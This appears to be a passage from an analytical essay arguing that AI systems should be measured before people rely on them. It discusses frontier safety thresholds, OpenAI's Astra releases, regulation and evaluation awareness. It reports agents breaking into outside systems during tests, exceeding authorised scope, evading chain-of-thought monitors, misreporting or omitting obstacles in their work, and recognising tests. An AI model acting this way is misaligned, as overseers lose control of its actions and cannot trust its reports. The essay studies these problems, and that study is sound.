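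Pan and colleagues expect that human review could remain a deliberate part of the design. The cost example partly supports this, since a $2 review is worthwhile as long as the agent fails on at least about one request in 450. But if mistakes are cheap, review may disappear quickly as agents improve.

### Capability thresholds

A company that releases a model to the public faces a harder decision than the retailer, because it does not know what every user will do with the model, and the damage may fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Several AI developers have therefore published safety policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies share features including conditions for halting development, a schedule for evaluations and a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in testing.

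OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area of risk, a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

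In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

Safeguards during development matter because a test can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation.

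### Why "cannot rule out" is a result

OpenAI first applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. In its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, OpenAI had judged the previous model very capable in cybersecurity but below High. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the new model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

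Tests by Irregular, an AI security company, help explain the doubt. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex did well on limited tasks, such as explaining a vulnerability, but completed none of the long attack scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Irregular describes High as a conservative classification that early-warning scores can trigger.

A single successful attack can show that a model has a capability, but a hundred failures do not rule it out, because the evaluators may have used poor prompts or the wrong tools. Similarly, after 50 flawless trials, the retailer still could not conclude that the agent fails at most 1% of the time, because that result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

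The company still has to act, and one possible error is much worse than the other. Treating a harmless model as dangerous wastes money on safeguards and annoys some legitimate users, while treating a dangerous model as harmless may lead to severe harm to third parties. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that safeguards costing $20 million would prevent $1 billion of damage if it does. The expected benefit is $100 million, so the safeguards are worthwhile even though the model is probably harmless.

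The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex were fairly light. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send risky traffic to an older, less capable model.

A precautionary finding is easy to misreport. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" High, while the company said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence. A more serious problem is that a developer can fail to rule out a capability just as easily because the test is weak as because the model is strong, so the finding is weaker evidence about the model each time a developer relies on it. Developers need to keep testing after adding safeguards.

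### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI kept testing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that was not done under stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

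| Date in 2026 | Model | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cannot rule out High in cybersecurity | Release with High safeguards |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Pause work without stricter controls |
| 1–3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical | Release, with advanced cyber functions for a small group |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Does not stay reliably within its authorised scope | Shelve |
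| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in AI self-improvement | Release |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

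The perfect benchmark score was probably the least useful part of this evidence. The benchmark was saturated, may have been contaminated, and tested only known flaws, so it could not establish that Astra could find unknown ones. The experts' work directly addressed the definition of Critical.

OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers that monitor conversations, would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's post does not give the number of runs. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be about 3%.

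The UK's AI Security Institute obtained a less favourable result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra completed unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. It sometimes continued after the evaluators told it the targets were out of bounds. These tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the institute noted that the model may have acted differently if it recognised the simulation. The results undermine any general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol, though they do not contradict OpenAI's tests, which involved other tasks.

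One of OpenAI's safeguards for Astra is to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and could sometimes evade the monitors when evaluators instructed it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it violated restrictions less often overall.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. Its capabilities were not the problem, since OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for communicating with users about its work, but gave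 no figure for that bar.

Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

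The omissions are uncomfortably similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI became more lenient. thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That is plausible, although more signs that the model recognises tests do not show how much this changed its behaviour.

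### Two releases of one model

Anthropic sometimes makes different deployment decisions for different users of the same model. Its *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The retailer similarly lets an agent pay small refunds by itself but sends large ones to a clerk.

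Anthropic also judges some new models by comparing them with older ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new worrying tendencies. This saves a great deal of work, but because capabilities are uneven, a model that is no stronger overall could still be stronger at one dangerous task. Any error in the first assessment would also carry over to the second.

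Anthropic has moved away from strict thresholds more generally. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include more evidence, but it will be harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken its own rules.

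### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act now requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. They must use up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, which includes using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

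California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require an independent audit, so a company can comply with tests it designs and runs itself.

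In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). It notes that the legal duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, while the Preparedness Framework does not, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under the EU rules, OpenAI will review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months and must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do.

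Organisations that use AI in areas the Act calls high-risk, such as hiring and credit, will have other EU duties, including keeping logs and arranging human oversight. According to Solozobov, these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so whether to test it will likely remain a business decision for the retailer.

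Keeping logs does not guarantee that anyone can work out what went wrong. Solozobov built 64 artificial cases in which an investigator has to establish who authorised an agent's action and under what policy. In 75% of them, a check only for whether a log existed wrongly rated the evidence as sufficient. He removed information from the cases on purpose, so the figure does not measure how often real logs are inadequate. The result is still a good reason for the retailer to record which version of its policy and model produced each refund.

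### Companies that set and test their own thresholds

OpenAI ran most of the tests, which gives any developer room to make favourable choices. It also wrote the definition of Critical, judged the safeguards and made the release decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the framework does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

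OpenAI can also change the rules. Eleven days after first suspecting that Astra was Critical, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which outlined plans to revise the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

This criticism has reasonable replies. A developer has the best access to its own models, and fixed rules would soon be out of date. METR lists regular updating as a common feature of these policies, and the revisions OpenAI announced in August were meant to add safeguards during training. OpenAI has also made decisions that cost it money. It paused some training for two weeks, shelved a model it had planned to sell, and estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*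 (2026) has sections on tests by the UK institute and the independent evaluator Apollo Research.

These decisions are good evidence that the thresholds influence what OpenAI does. The objection about assurance still stands, because the company used the same discretion to shelve GPT-6.1 and to release GPT-6.2. A developer could answer much of that objection by publishing its standard before the tests, as the retailer should. For example, it could commit to releasing a model only if outside evaluators found no unauthorised attacks in 3,000 varied trials, and publicly explain any later change to that number.

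## The argument that measurement must come before trust

Trust here means willingness to rely on a system without checking each result. A retailer that lets an agent pay refunds without review trusts the agent. Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence about how the system performs in the specific use. The retailer could easily trust the agent without such evidence, for instance if it chose the agent after a polished sales demonstration.

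### What makes trust warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in terms of a "contract", meaning a specific thing that a system is supposed to do. A person trusts the system to keep a contract if she believes that it can and accepts the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and her trust is warranted only if she trusts the system because it is trustworthy. The retailer might have warranted trust in an agent to add up receipts but no good reason to trust it to spot fraud.

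This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, secretly make it worse, and measure their trust again. A retailer that audits a sample of the agent's refunds every week would soon trust the worse agent less. A retailer that trusted the agent because of its smooth interface would trust it as much as before, so its trust was unwarranted even if the original agent was good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If the original agent was good, the second retailer's trust was appropriate only by luck, and it may stop being appropriate when the developer updates the model.

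People can gain warranted trust in a system by understanding how it reaches its decisions or by observing what it does. Jacovi and colleagues argue that in the second case, people are trusting the evaluation. The test cases must represent the ones the system will handle in use, that use must not change much afterwards, and the scoring must reflect what people trust the system to do. A test of simple refunds that checks only the amount paid gives little reason to trust an agent with angry customers.

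### The argument in four premises

The case for measuring first now looks like this:

1. The capabilities of AI systems are uneven.
2. People who have seen a few of a system's answers are bad at predicting where else it will succeed.
3. In many uses, errors are costly or hard to notice.
4. In such uses, people should rely on a system only if they have good evidence that its errors will be rare or mild enough to tolerate.

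The conclusion is that reliance in these uses should wait until someone has measured how the system performs there.

The first premise is well supported, although models that rank highly on one benchmark tend to rank highly on others. But that premise alone would not require formal measurement. Clerks have uneven abilities too, and a manager who has worked with one for a week usually knows which jobs to give to somebody else. The argument needs the second premise to rule out managing an AI system this way.

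The third premise is true of refunds. A customer who receives too little will probably complain, while one who receives too much may keep quiet. If the agent makes 300 mistakes a week, half in each direction, complaints will reveal at most about 150 of them, and the retailer would underestimate how often the agent is wrong. Professionals can also miss errors, as the consultants did when GPT-4 misled them.

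The fourth premise is a norm, and few people would reject it outright. People who object to the argument usually accept this premise but deny that prior measurement is the only or best way to get the evidence.

### How people generalise from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the second premise directly. They start from the observation that people choose what to use a model for, and that their choices depend on what they have seen it do. A model's performance in use is then

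Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of model *f*'s work that consists of question *x*, given what people believe about the model, and *t* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark fixes the shares in advance. In this formula, a better model can shift the shares toward questions it gets wrong.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If she then gives the second model equal amounts of all three kinds of work, it will get a third of her questions wrong, while the first model, which she uses only for arithmetic,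 will make no mistakes.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral reasoning. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them. They collected 18,972 examples.

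People's revisions followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey, predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether an estimate would change. According to its predictions, a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change people's minds. Some inferences that seemed reasonable were wrong. For example, Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but then got a sum of small whole numbers wrong.

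The researchers then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight models, and compared those expectations with the models' real answers. For each question, the score was

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the estimated belief that the answer will be correct, and α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to reject a right one. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so an α of 99 corresponds to a threshold of 99%. The table shows four of the models, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1.

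| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when both kinds of mistake mattered equally, but worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where errors have serious consequences.

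That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean people gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. The difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca is tiny, comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and is reported without a margin of error. The pairs were also chosen at random, so the scores probably reflect what people already expected of language models more than what they learned from an answer. The calculus example proves that a more capable model can do worse in use, but the survey is weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

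It is better evidence for the second premise itself, since people expected success on many questions that the models got wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, in which people predicted an agent's performance on one task from its performance on another. They did well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model.

The survey has other limits. Participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates, whereas a clerk who used the retailer's agent every day would see thousands. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and people may have become better judges since. Designers can also help users. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* cites a system that gave advice only when it was likely to help, which led to better decisions than constant advice did. Building such a system requires first measuring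 where its advice helps.

### When a general score is enough

For low-stakes work, a general index of capability may be enough evidence. Suppose the retailer wants a model to suggest titles for its product pages, and a bad title costs about 50 cents to fix. If the model writes 10,000 titles a week and 3% are bad, fixing them costs $150 a week. A special test that cost $5,000 would take more than 33 weeks to pay for itself, even if it led the retailer to a model that made no mistakes. The retailer should simply pick a model with a good general score.

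This objection is correct, and Jacovi and colleagues would say that such a case hardly involves trust, because trust requires a real risk. But the objection depends on knowing that the stakes are low. A product title that wrongly calls a toy safe for babies does far more than 50 cents of harm, and the person harmed may be a customer who had no say in the decision. The retailer can skip the test only if it has considered the worst plausible error as well as the typical one.

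### Learning from limited deployment

Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails. No benchmark covers her clients, and nobody can build one for every possible task. It may be better to start using the model on a small scale and watch what happens.

Limited deployment has an advantage over testing. Jacovi and colleagues regard the cases a system meets after release as the most representative evidence of its behaviour, because they come from actual use. Some company leaders seem to agree. Esposito and Zhang report that Microsoft's chief executive has called for continuous monitoring after deployment as well as evaluation before it. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra for a period before making it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. OpenAI's monitoring system could alert people who could stop the model's work.

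However, limited deployment is a way of measuring a system in its intended use. This fits the argument, since a system can be used before anyone trusts it. While clerks review every refund, the retailer is not yet relying on the agent. It could then let the agent settle 200 requests alone, with a cap of $50 on each refund. The retailer would know in advance that it could lose at most $10,000 to wrong refunds.

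The retailer would still benefit from testing the agent first, because it can't choose which customers turn up during a trial. If one request in 500 involves a stolen gift card, a trial with 1,000 requests will include two such requests on average and has a 14% chance of including none, while a test could include 50 of them.

Monitoring also takes time to detect a problem. Suppose the agent normally fails on 1% of requests, and clerks check a random 100 of the 10,000 it settles each week. If the retailer investigates whenever they find at least four failures, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of normal weeks. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, the clerks will notice in the first week about 74% of the time. By then the agent will have made around 500 mistakes. That may be tolerable for small refunds, but not for dangerous medical advice.

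Trial and error is a good substitute for further testing only when people can see the errors, limit the damage and reverse most of it. When one failure could be disastrous, they need strong evidence that the system is reliable before using it on a real case.

### Checking every result

If someone checks every result, nobody has to trust the system. Suppose a clerk takes *d* minutes to settle a request herself and *c* minutes to check the agent's decision, and she settles the request again whenever the agent is wrong. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time per request is *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The agent saves time whenever

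*p* > *c*/*d*.

If settling a request takes six minutes and checking the agent's answer takes one, the agent saves time as long as it is right in more than 17% of cases. If checking takes five minutes, the threshold rises to 83%.

So when checks are quick, even a poor agent can be useful, and the retailer doesn't need to know the agent's success rate beforehand. The clerk will learn it as she works. At worst, the retailer wastes a few days of checking before it gives up.

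But the retailer then has to trust the check. A clerk can see in a minute whether a refund matches the receipt, but she might have to repeat the whole investigation to find out whether a vase arrived broken. She may also become careless after approving a hundred correct decisions. Checking can replace prior measurement where it takes little work and catches nearly all the errors that matter. In other cases, the retailer has to measure how well the clerks check.

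### What a passed test leaves open

Software engineers have long warned that tests can reveal faults but can't prove there are none, and the same is true of tests of AI systems. Six days after publishing its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added the caveat that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A passed test can even do harm. Suppose the retailer's agent fails on 1% of requests, or 100 a week, but a test that left out the difficult ones found no failures. With a $50 cap on refunds, those failures cost at most $5,000 a week. If the retailer removes the cap because of this result and each failure then costs $1,000, it will lose $100,000 a week, far more than if it had skipped the test, distrusted the agent and kept the cap.

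This is a good argument against drawing broad conclusions from a test, but testing is still worthwhile. People without test results still form opinions, often from a demonstration or a few conversations, and the survey gives little reason to think those opinions are safer. A well-designed test can support a limited claim, such as that the agent probably fails on fewer than 1% of requests like the ones in the test. The retailer should describe those requests when it reports the result, and keep any safeguard that costs little, even if the agent did well.

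### Models that recognise a test

Even a limited claim assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, casts doubt on that assumption.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After reading a record, a model answered up to five questions about it, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to hurt anyone. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be chance. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

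A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues build on, found scores of up to 0.83, but it used different records and methods, so the two sets of figures don't establish a trend. The newer study measures what models can do when asked, so it does not show that they think about tests unprompted or behave differently because of them. Its examples of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

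A model can register the difference between a test and an ordinary conversation without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could separate test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The classifier may have partly picked up the style of exam questions. Still, an evaluator who finds no mention of a test in a transcript can't conclude that the model did not recognise it.

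The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to express less awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which the models' own statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

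If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a larger test won't help. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test cases and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks one in 5% of all other cases. The test will show violations in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of cases. Thousands more trials would only make the evaluator more certain of the 1%, while the rate in real use is 5%. A test can also overstate violations. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that nothing there has real consequences.

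*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, and that Apollo cited the model's strong evaluation awareness as one reason. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

That makes Astra's best safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authorised scope. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, questions whether such results show better alignment, partly because the model may have recognised the test. The 0% figure can't rule that out. The UK institute's less favourable results for Astra are another reason not to rely on that figure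 alone.

Evaluation awareness weakens tests in artificial settings much more than measurement in real use. A model can recognise a test only if something about it differs from ordinary work. If the retailer's agent handles live requests and clerks review its decisions afterwards, the agent sees the same thing it would see without the review. Developers testing for dangerous behaviour can't rely on this, because they need to find it before it affects real people. They can instead measure how recognisable each test is and publish that figure with the result, as Li and colleagues advise. Tests also need to be contained, because in 2026 agents under test reached real outside systems.

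### The conclusion that survives

These objections narrow the conclusion but do not overturn it. Where errors are harmful or hard to notice, people should not rely on an AI system's unchecked results until they have evidence that its failures are rare and mild enough to accept. That evidence must come from the intended use or something very close to it, through a test, a limited deployment or a period of full review. The more damage a failure could do, the more evidence they need before exposing people to the system.

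People don't need to measure a system before relying on it if its errors do little harm and are easy to notice, or if they can easily check every result and catch nearly every error that matters. They can also begin a trial without knowing the failure rate, provided they have limited the possible damage and everyone who bears the risk can reasonably accept it. A retailer that opens a second shop with the same products, policy and kind of customer can rely largely on evidence from the first.

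The decision is harder when waiting is also dangerous. If the alternative to an unproven system is no help at all, it may be right to use the system on weaker evidence. The user should compare the likely results of using it with those of going without. In the medical experiment, people with AI chose the right course of action about as often as people without it, so even a system with extensive knowledge may not improve on what people would do without it.

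Trust in the agent can also stop being warranted when the model, the refund policy or the fraudsters' methods change. After any such change, the retailer should bring back the review and the cap until it has measured the agent again.
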